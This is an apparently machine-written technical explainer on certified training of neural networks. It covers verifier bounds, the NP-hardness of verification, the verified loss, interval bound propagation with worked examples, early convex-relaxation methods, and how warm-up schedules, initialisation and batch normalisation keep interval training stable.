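# Certified training: teaching neural networks with losses computed from verifier bounds

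## What must be proved about a network, and why is proof hard?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can afterwards prove something about their behaviour. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and their vulnerability to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. Many defences withstood the attacks their inventors tried but failed against attacks designed specifically to break them. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark and code library for certified training, gives this experience as the reason the field turned to proofs.

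A neural network verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. The obvious way to use one is to run it on a trained network. Certified training also runs part of the verifier on every example during training, and penalises the network when the requirement looks hard to prove.

### The requirement

A classifier takes an input x, here an image in the form of a list of numbers, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. Write y for the correct class and z_i(x) for the logit of class i. The margin for a wrong class i is then

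m_i(x) = z_y(x) − z_i(x).

If a picture shows a cat and the logits are 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −0.3 for ship, the margins are 1.5 for dog and 4.4 for ship. The network classifies the input correctly when every margin is positive.

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. The idea is wider than image recognition. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, and one of their specifications required the network to report "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. For image classifiers the standard specification is robustness around a given image x:

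for all x′ with |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every input value j: m_i(x′) > 0 for every wrong class i.

The number ε is the perturbation radius. The set of all such x′ is the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x, in which all input values can change at once, each increasing or decreasing by up to ε. The requirement is local, so a proof for one photograph of a cat covers that photograph and its near copies, but another photograph needs its own proof.

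### What a verifier computes

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) treats verification as the problem of finding, for each wrong class, the smallest margin that any x′ in the ball produces. If all these minima are positive, the requirement holds. Most verifiers begin with a sound bound, a number b_i that is easier to compute and guaranteed to lie at or below the true minimum. If b_i is positive for every wrong class, the proof is complete. If some b_i is negative, the network may fail somewhere in the ball, or the bound may be loose, meaning well below the true minimum. An incomplete verifier stops there without an answer, while a complete verifier always reaches one given enough time.

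Going from incomplete to complete verification depends on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function that most of these networks apply at each hidden neuron. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged (its active phase) and turns a negative number into 0 (its inactive phase), so it is linear in each phase. Once the phase of every ReLU is known, the whole network is linear and the minimum is easy to find. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive within the specified set.

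Bounding neurons separately can give a bound too loose to prove a true specification, even in a very small network. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. The specification requires an output below 1.5. It is true, because the output equals |x| and never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 2 on the sum. This bound is sound, but it doesn't prove the specification because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never both positive. Splitting the problem by the sign of x makes the proof possible. When x is 0 or more, the second neuron outputs 0, and when x is 0 or less, the first does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the specification.

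In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the problem, splits it where the bound is too loose, and repeats this on the pieces until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best-performing tools combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

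### Why exact proof is expensive

Each split turns one case into two, so n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues observed that general-purpose solvers run into this growth in practice. Their own algorithm, Reluplex, puts off each split as long as it can. That helps a good deal, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

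There is a theoretical reason to expect that no fast method works for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some input in the set breaks the output condition is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method of finding one, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them.

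The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q1, q2 and q3 be the values of the three terms of a clause. A single ReLU can check the clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. The sum of these results over n clauses is n only if the assignment satisfies every clause. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

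The original proof was flawed. It needs each input to represent true or false, but network inputs are real numbers, so a value such as 0.4 is possible. Katz and colleagues added neurons to force each input close to 0 or 1, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that these neurons allow every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with neurons that compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof and found that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the choice of phases.

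A robustness proof must show that no input breaks the condition. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete, even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. A single counterexample is enough to refute a robustness claim, but as far as anyone knows, a true claim may have no short proof.

The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, which may look nothing like the networks people train. Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) examines part of this concern by adding independent random noise to every parameter of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that verification remains hard in the worst case, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, so the hard cases do not depend on exact, carefully chosen weights. This does not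 imply that every trained network is hard to verify, and certified training looks for networks on which proofs take little computation.

Run time can vary widely on a single network. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Around one of their five input points, Reluplex proved robustness at a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds. At 0.025 the proof took 221 seconds, at 0.05 it took 1,331, and at 0.1 it took 14,560, or about four hours. A larger ball leaves more ReLUs unstable, and each of these may need a split.

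### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an example. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which one can write in terms of the margins alone:

L(x) = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i(x))), with the sum over every wrong class i.

It falls whenever a margin grows. To obtain a robust network one would like to lower the loss at the worst point of each ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit Madry and colleagues with the standard statement of this aim, a min-max problem:

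choose the network parameters that minimise the average, over training examples, of max L(x′) for x′ in the ball around x.

Computing the inner maximum is as hard as exact verification, and training would have to do it again for every example at every step. Both main approaches therefore replace the maximum with another quantity.

Adversarial training replaces the maximum by the loss at one bad point. An attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the ball, takes repeated steps in a direction that raises the loss, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the ball. Call the result x_adv. Since x_adv is only one point of the ball, its loss can never exceed the maximum. Certified training puts the sound bounds b_i in place of the margins, which yields the verified loss. No margin in the ball lies below its b_i, so the verified loss can never fall below the maximum.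 Hence

L(x_adv) ≤ max L(x′) ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)).

Suppose there are only two classes and the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is 0.2. The network is then robust at this input, and its true worst-case loss is 0.60. An attack that finds a point with margin 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47. A verifier that can guarantee only a margin of −0.4 gives a verified loss of 0.91 and fails to prove that the network is robust. With more than two classes, the right-hand side can exceed the maximum even if every b_i is exact, because the worst point for one wrong class need not be the worst point for another.

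Certified training therefore uses the specification twice. During training, a fast verifier uses it to compute a loss for each example, and the optimiser lowers that loss. After training, a stronger verifier checks whether the finished network meets the same specification. The guarantee comes from this second check, so the proof is unaffected when some newer methods let the training loss fall below the true maximum.

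The verifier usually runs out of time on networks trained only against attacks. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images on such networks and obtained no certificate. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points the attack finds, but it doesn't train the network to have stable ReLUs or tight bounds.

### How researchers measure the result

Papers on certified training commonly report three percentages. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that stay correct under the attacks tried, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class over the whole perturbation set. The true share of robust inputs lies between adversarial and certified accuracy. One network in the comparison by Mao and colleagues had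 a natural accuracy of 78.82%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%, so about 3% of the test images withstood the attack but were not certified.

The usual benchmarks are three datasets of small labelled images. The last column of the table gives the natural accuracy that Mao and colleagues measured after ordinary training of CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used to compare most certified training methods.

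| Data set | Images | Input values | Usual radii | Natural accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 28×28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | everyday objects and animals, colour, 64×64 pixels, 200 classes | 12,288 | 1/255 | 47.96% |

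The fractions come from the way computers store pictures. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A radius of 1/255 or 2/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by one or two steps, which a person would normally not notice. At 8/255, about 3% of the range, some faint grain may show in smooth areas. The MNIST radius of 0.3 is far larger: black background can turn dark grey and white strokes light grey, though the digit stays readable. Even at 2/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to five whole-number levels, which makes about 10^2147 possible images around a single photograph. The specification also covers all the fractional values in between.

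For networks produced by certified training, a verifier can prove robustness or find a counterexample on most test images, but some images remain undecided. The VNN-COMP report describes six such networks, standard and widened versions of CNN7, which one benchmark's proposer trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with a recent certified method. He ran α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness queries about these networks, and 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The undecided share ranged from 1.32% for the widened CIFAR-10 network at the larger perturbation radius to 14.33% for the widened CIFAR-10 network at the smaller radius.

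## How does a bound on the outputs become a training loss?

With ten classes, each training image has nine margin bounds b_i, but training minimises a single number. The verified loss combines the bounds into one number by using them in place of the margins in the classification loss. Wong and Kolter (2017) proved in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that this number is never below the true worst-case loss, provided the classification loss meets two conditions.

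### Why the verified loss is an upper bound

The classification loss must stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount, and it must never fall when the logit of a wrong class rises. Cross-entropy meets both conditions because it depends only on the margins, the differences between the true class's logit and each wrong class's logit. A common shift does not change the margins, and the loss rises when a margin shrinks.

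To prove the result, take any input x′ in the ball and subtract the correct class's logit z_y(x′) from every logit. The correct class now has the score 0, and each wrong class i has the score −m_i(x′). This is a common shift, so the loss has not changed. Now replace each score −m_i(x′) by −b_i. Since m_i(x′) is at least b_i, every wrong-class score rises or stays where it was, so the loss cannot fall. The new scores, 0 for the correct class and −b_i for each wrong class, are the same whichever x′ one started from. Their loss is therefore at least as large as the loss at every point of the ball, including the worst one:

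max L(x′) ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)).

The proof uses only the soundness of the bounds, so it applies to any sound verifier. The code changes little, because the loss can be written as standard cross-entropy applied to the vector of negated bounds, as in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021).

The two conditions exclude some losses, such as squared error, which changes when all logits shift together. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 5 and 4, and the target scores are 1 and 0. The squared error is 16 + 16 = 32. The margin is 1, and if the bound is also exactly 1, the shifted scores are 0 and −1, whose squared error is only 2. The number computed from the bound is then far below the real loss.

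Wong and Kolter note that the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, also meets the conditions. For this loss, the inequality implies that an attack within the radius can cause at most as many errors as there are test images without a proof, which is the reasoning behind certified accuracy. The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so training uses cross-entropy instead.

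Cross-entropy also gives the most weight to the smallest margin bounds. With three classes and bounds of 2 and −0.4 on the two margins, a small increase in the −0.4 bound reduces the loss about eleven times as much as the same increase in the other. Training therefore works mainly on the wrong classes that are hardest to rule out.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave a reason to prefer an upper bound on the worst-case loss to the lower bound that an attack provides. If an attack misses the inputs where a network's loss is highest, the training loss is too low, and minimising it can lead to a network whose weaknesses the attack misses. A loose upper bound makes the training loss too high, so the optimiser tends to move away from networks where the bound is loose.

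### Interval bound propagation

The optimiser needs the slope of the verified loss with respect to every weight, so each step of the bound calculation must be differentiable. The calculation must also be fast, because training repeats it for every example. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method that meets both requirements. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. At the input, μ is the image and every entry of r is ε.

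Fully connected and convolutional layers multiply their inputs by a weight matrix W and add a bias. For such a layer the rules are

new μ = W μ + bias
new r = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because each input can move in either direction. If a neuron computes 3p − 2q, and p and q can each move by 0.1, the result moves furthest when p rises and q falls, and the change is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The bias shifts the whole interval and does not affect its width.

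An activation function such as ReLU never decreases when its input rises. The smallest input therefore gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest, so IBP applies the function to the two ends of the interval:

new lower end = ReLU(old lower end)
new upper end = ReLU(old upper end).

The same rule applies to the sigmoid and tanh functions. IBP then converts the ends back into a centre and a radius for the next weight matrix. Lyu and colleagues instead split W into its positive and negative entries and multiply the lower and upper ends by the appropriate parts. Both methods give the same answer, but Gowal and colleagues prefer the centre and radius because that form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

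Computing a separate interval for each logit can make the bound on the margin, the correct-class logit minus a wrong-class logit, unnecessarily loose. Both logits depend on the same hidden neurons, but the lowest correct-class logit and the highest wrong-class logit may require different values of those neurons. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last weight matrix, which they call eliding the last layer. If W_y and W_i are the rows of that matrix for the correct class and for wrong class i, the margin is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, with weights W_y − W_i. Its interval has radius |W_y − W_i| r, where r is the vector of the hidden neurons' interval radii. With separate logits, the radius would be (|W_y| + |W_i|) r, which is never smaller. In their experiments, elision improved verified accuracy by a small but consistent amount, especially for networks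 of limited capacity.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a classifier with two classes, two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
m = h1 + h2 − 0.4.

At the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons output 1 and the margin is 1.6. Let the perturbation radius be 0.6, so that x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6. IBP then gives these intervals:

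| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| x1 − x2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| h1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| h2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| m | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 4.0 |

The lower end for m is −0.4, so IBP cannot prove that the classification is robust.

It is robust, though. The output of a ReLU is never smaller than its input, so h1 + h2 is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1. Since x1 is at least 0.4, the sum is at least 0.8 and the margin is at least 0.4. The input (0.4, 0) has this margin, so 0.4 is the true worst-case margin.

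With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). It is 0.184 at the unperturbed input and 0.513 at the true worst point. The verified loss, computed from the IBP bound, is 0.913.

The gap between 0.4 and −0.4 comes from x2. For h1 to be 0, x2 must be −0.4 or lower, because x1 is at least 0.4. For h2 to be 0, x2 must be 0.4 or higher. No input does both, but the table bounds each neuron separately, so the last row combines the lowest value of h1 with the lowest value of h2. The same happened in the earlier example with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both neurons also depend on x1, but this doesn't loosen the bound, because x1 = 0.4 is the worst value for both. CROWN, a verifier that bounds the output by linear functions of the input, can cancel the two x2 terms.

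Elision lowers the verified loss for the same network. Suppose the margin comes from a correct-class logit of 2h1 + h2 − 0.4 and a wrong-class logit of h1. If IBP bounds the logits separately, the lowest correct-class logit is −0.4, when both neurons are 0, and the highest wrong-class logit is 2.2, when h1 is 2.2. The difference is −2.6, which gives a verified loss of 2.67, compared with 0.913 with elision. The separate bounds give a looser result because they use h1 = 0 for one logit and h1 = 2.2 for the other, and h1 can't have both values at once.

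### One training step

At a radius of 0.6, the gradient of the verified loss is zero for all six of the network's weights. IBP's lower bound on x1 + x2 is −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and a slight change in the weights leaves it at 0. The same is true of x1 − x2. Only the constant −0.4 has a nonzero gradient. Raising it would help this example but hurt examples of the other class, so its gradients tend to cancel over a balanced training set.

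Gowal and colleagues reduce this difficulty by starting training at a radius of 0 and slowly increasing it, and by adding the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input to the verified loss. In the same network at a radius of 0.4, the lower bound on each hidden neuron is 0.2, the IBP bound on the margin is 0, and the true worst margin is 0.8.

At this radius, the lower ends of h1 and h2 are each 0.6 times the neuron's weight on x1 minus 0.4 times the absolute value of its weight on x2. Gradient descent therefore increases the weights on x1 and moves the weights on x2 towards 0. It also increases the two output weights, because both hidden neurons now have positive lower ends.

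With a learning rate of 0.5 and the constant held fixed, one step raises the weights on x1 from 1 to 1.15, shrinks those on x2 from ±1 to ±0.9, and raises the output weights from 1 to 1.05. The IBP bound rises from 0 to 0.29, and the true worst margin from 0.8 to 1.05.

Most of the gain in true robustness comes from the x1 weights, with a little from the output weights. The x2 weights affect only how easy robustness is to prove. While both neurons are active, x2 cancels out of the margin, but IBP still widens both intervals to account for it. In the original network at a radius of 0.6, shrinking only the x2 weights from ±1 to ±0.25 leaves the true worst margin at 0.4 but raises the IBP bound from −0.4 to 0.1, which proves the specification. Both ReLUs are now active over the entire ball, so a complete verifier would have no ReLUs to split.

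Adversarial training would not make this change. Within the ball of radius 0.4, the margin of the original network is 2x1 − 0.4. A PGD attack that starts at the input (1, 0) moves x1 down to 0.6 and leaves x2 at 0, since x2 does not affect the margin. The slope for each x2 weight is proportional to x2, so it is also 0. The attack finds the true worst point, but the resulting training step leaves the network as hard to bound as before.

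Training on the verified loss can also narrow an interval by making a neuron inactive throughout the ball. Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons become inactive during IBP training, and they suspect this limits what the network can represent.

### The first certified training methods

Two groups independently developed certified training with convex relaxations, which replace the exact set of possible neuron values with a larger set that is easier to search. Both groups reported error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracies given here.

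Wong and Kolter relax the unstable ReLUs, whose inputs range from a negative lower bound l to a positive upper bound u. The graph of the exact output is a bent line, flat up to 0 and rising afterwards. The relaxation lets the output take any value in the triangle between that bent line and the straight line joining its two ends. Every constraint is then linear, so finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with reliable solvers.

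Solving such a program for every image and every wrong class during training would take too long. Wong and Kolter used the program's dual, a companion problem in which any allowed solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass used to compute gradients, so one modified backward pass gives a sound bound on the margin without a solver. The method also finds l and u for every hidden neuron with the same technique, layer by layer. This requires a pass for each input value and another for each unstable neuron, which Wong and Kolter identify as the part that scales worst.

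On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, their network with two convolutional layers reached a natural accuracy of 98.20% and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. Its accuracy under PGD was 95.89%, so at most about 1.7% of the test images withstood the attack without being certified. An ordinarily trained network had a natural accuracy of 98.93%, but PGD reduced it to 18.32% and the verifier certified no images. Training the certified network took about five hours on one graphics processor. According to the paper, this is between 100 and 1,000 times the computation needed for ordinary training.

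Raghunathan and colleagues instead bounded how fast the margin can change within the ball. The margin at any x′ in the ball is at least the margin at x minus ε times the largest sum, anywhere in the ball, of the margin's absolute slopes with respect to each input coordinate. For a network with one hidden layer, those slopes depend on the derivative of each ReLU, which is always between 0 and 1. Their method lets each derivative take any value in that range, even if no input produces it.

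On the hand-worked network, this gives the exact worst case. If s1 and s2 are the derivatives of the two ReLUs, the slope of the margin is s1 + s2 with respect to x1 and s1 − s2 with respect to x2. The absolute values of these slopes sum to at most 2, so the margin in the ball of radius 0.6 is at least 1.6 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. The slopes of the two neurons with respect to x2 have opposite signs, and adding them before taking absolute values keeps the cancellation that IBP loses.

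In general, finding the largest sum of slopes is a problem similar to MAXCUT, which is NP-hard. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore relaxed it further into a semidefinite program, an optimisation over a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can handle such programs efficiently at moderate size. The relaxation loosens the bound, which falls from 0.4 to 0.15 on the small network, but this is still enough for a proof. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes works for the whole dataset. During training, a dual form only requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the method adds the resulting penalty to the ordinary loss.

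On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained with the semidefinite bound, reached 95.8% natural accuracy and 65% certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter certified 94.18%, but their network was deeper, and the semidefinite method applied only to networks with a single hidden layer. When Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same small architecture, each bound worked only on the network trained with it. The semidefinite bound certified 65% of test images on the network trained with it and 7% on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. Wong and Kolter's bound certified 1% and 74% on the same two networks. Under PGD attack, the networks kept accuracies of 85% and 78%, respectively, so both were far more accurate under attack than the mismatched bounds could certify.

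The same three researchers later proposed a tighter relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) reports meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without this relaxation.

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) uses a technique from program analysis called abstract interpretation. It runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs at once, such as intervals, with a rule for how each operation changes the description. Their system, DiffAI, made these rules differentiable so that they could be used to train a network, and it offered several descriptions that trade speed against precision. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, extended DiffAI to ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, whereas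 the first attempts at provable training had used at most two convolutional layers.

Interval bounds looked like the least promising choice. Wong and Kolter had tested similar layer-by-layer bounds on a small network with random weights. One output varied between 1.81 and 1.85. Their own relaxation followed this range closely, but the layer-by-layer bounds gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were essentially vacuous and of no particular use for robust classification.

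Gowal and colleagues showed that this conclusion does not hold for networks trained with interval bounds. They used intervals as DiffAI had, but changed the loss, elided the last layer and gradually raised the radius. After training, they checked each network with a complete verifier, switching to a weaker method if the verifier took more than ten minutes on an image. The table compares their certified accuracies with the best earlier results for a single network. The last column gives the share of images that IBP alone could certify on their networks.

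| Benchmark | Best earlier result | IBP training, complete verifier | IBP training, IBP bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% | 97.08% |
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% | 31.56% |

The small difference between the last two columns shows that, after training, bounds that were useless on random weights certified almost as many images as a complete verifier. In a toy experiment with two inputs, Gowal and colleagues saw the output intervals start out very loose and tighten during training.

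Part of IBP's advantage was speed. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. IBP's speed allowed larger networks and a wider search for good training settings. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 230,000 hidden neurons using IBP, but could not scale Wong and Kolter's method beyond their medium-sized network, which had 47,000. A comparison of the best results therefore reflects both how tight each method's bounds are and how large a network it can train.

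On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the method from Wong and Kolter's line of work still slightly outperformed IBP. IBP's bounds after training were also loosest on this benchmark, where they certified 44.12% of images and the complete verifier certified 50.02%.

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, reduced to 64×64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, IBP certified 6.13% of the validation images, while random guessing would get 0.1% right. The network classified 15.96% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training. The conference version of the paper is *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019).

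## How is interval training kept stable?

Gowal and colleagues needed 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training data, to train their best interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255. Shorter training often failed, and the problem starts with the size of the intervals in an untrained network.

### What goes wrong at the start

Interval widths compound from layer to layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki et al., 2019) illustrates this with a square of inputs that a layer rotates by 45 degrees. IBP has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one, whose sides are √2 times as long, and the next layer starts from that larger square. Eight such rotations return every point to its starting place, but the interval bounds are by then 16 times too wide.

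Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out the growth for random weights. If each neuron has n inputs, its interval width is the sum of n input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. The ReLU before the layer halves the average width, because a random interval is as likely to lie on the negative side, where the ReLU flattens it, as on the positive side. The growth factor per layer is therefore

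(n / 2) × average |weight|.

PyTorch's default random weights have an average absolute value of 1/(2√n), so the factor is √n / 4. The table applies this factor to CNN7 without batch normalisation, for a CIFAR-10 image at radius 8/255, where the input intervals are 16/255 (about 0.063) wide. The first layer's factor is twice as large because no ReLU comes before that layer.

| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Growth factor | Average interval width after the layer |
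|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.0 | 0.98 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.5 | 420 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.3 | 19,000 |
| Output | 512 | 5.7 | 108,000 |

Almost all of this width is looseness, because terms with opposite signs cannot cancel in the interval rule. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that for randomly initialised networks without activation functions, the ratio of the true output width to the IBP width falls polynomially as the layers get wider and exponentially as the network gets deeper.

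With logit intervals this wide, the verified loss starts in the tens of thousands. A network can reduce it to log 10, about 2.3, by giving all ten classes the same score, without learning anything about the images. If every neuron in one hidden layer is inactive over the whole ball, the output is the same for every image and the later intervals have no width. The weights then receive no gradient, and only the biases after that layer can still change.

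The verified loss pushes networks toward inactive neurons, because these add no interval width. Shi and colleagues found that about 91% of the neurons in a CNN7 trained without batch normalisation were inactive.

Training can also stall without collapsing. Morawiecki and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255 with the original IBP procedure. Its natural accuracy soon reached about 80%, but for more than 100 epochs IBP certified no test images.

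### Raising the radius and mixing in the clean loss

The oldest remedy for instability is the warm-up, in which Gowal and colleagues raised the radius slowly from 0. At radius 0 the verified loss equals the ordinary loss. Each small increase widens intervals that training has already narrowed, so the loss stays in a range where its gradient is useful. Gowal and colleagues found the warm-up necessary, and theirs lasted 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised the radius 2.5 times faster on MNIST, with a target of 0.4, training did not converge.

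Shi and colleagues raise the radius exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly afterwards, which keeps it very small while training is least stable. The final training radius can also differ from the radius used for verification. MNIST networks to be verified at 0.1 are often trained at 0.2, and Gowal and colleagues found that such networks generalise better. On CIFAR-10, earlier work trained at 1.1 times the test radius, but Shi and colleagues saw little benefit.

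The second schedule concerns the weight κ (kappa) in the loss of Gowal and colleagues:

loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss.

They start with κ = 1 and lower it gradually to 1/2, which gave them networks with higher natural accuracy. The hand-worked network from the previous section shows why the ordinary term also helps optimisation. At radius 0.6, its verified loss has no gradient for any weight. The ordinary loss still has a gradient, and following it raises the two weights on x1. Once these exceed 1.5, the lower bounds of the hidden neurons rise above 0 and the verified loss has a gradient again.

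### Changing the network's starting point and its layers

Shi and colleagues point out that a long warm-up is in effect a search for good initial weights, and that this search takes a lot of computation. They proposed choosing those weights directly, by drawing each one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, and the growth factor is exactly 1 for any n. For the fully connected layer in the table, this makes the typical weight about 1/40 as large as under PyTorch's default.

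Such small weights also shrink the differences between the network's outputs for different images, which can slow learning early in the warm-up, when the radius is tiny and training is almost ordinary. The usual initialisations instead make the intervals grow too much. Kaiming initialisation, designed to keep ordinary signals steady through ReLU layers, has an even larger interval growth factor than PyTorch's default, and it lowered certified accuracy from 32.99% to 31.93% in a 160-epoch test on CIFAR-10.

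The second change is batch normalisation before every ReLU. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a neuron's mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In certified training the mean and deviation come from the unperturbed images, so for IBP the layer is simply one more multiplication and addition. Earlier networks had such layers in some places only. Centring the neurons around zero makes it harder for most of them to drift to the inactive side. Shi and colleagues tested the two operations separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

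| Batch normalisation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 30.09% |
| Subtract the mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 31.93% |
| Divide by the deviation only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 32.22% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 34.42% |

The remaining neurons, 2 to 3% in each case, are unstable.

The third change adds two penalties to the loss during warm-up. One limits interval growth by comparing the average interval width in each hidden layer with the width at the input. A layer has no penalty if its intervals are, on average, at most twice as wide as those at the input. Beyond that the penalty rises, reaching 0.8 when they are ten times as wide, and it never exceeds 1. The loss uses the average of this penalty over the layers.

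The other penalty compares a layer's active and inactive neurons. It sums the interval centres of each group and takes the ratio of the two sums' absolute values. If the active neurons sum to 30 and the inactive ones to −120, the ratio is 0.25. The penalty applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other. A second ratio compares the groups' contributions to the variance of the centres in the same way. The weight on both penalties starts at 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and falls to 0 as the radius reaches its target, so the final phase trains on the verified loss alone.

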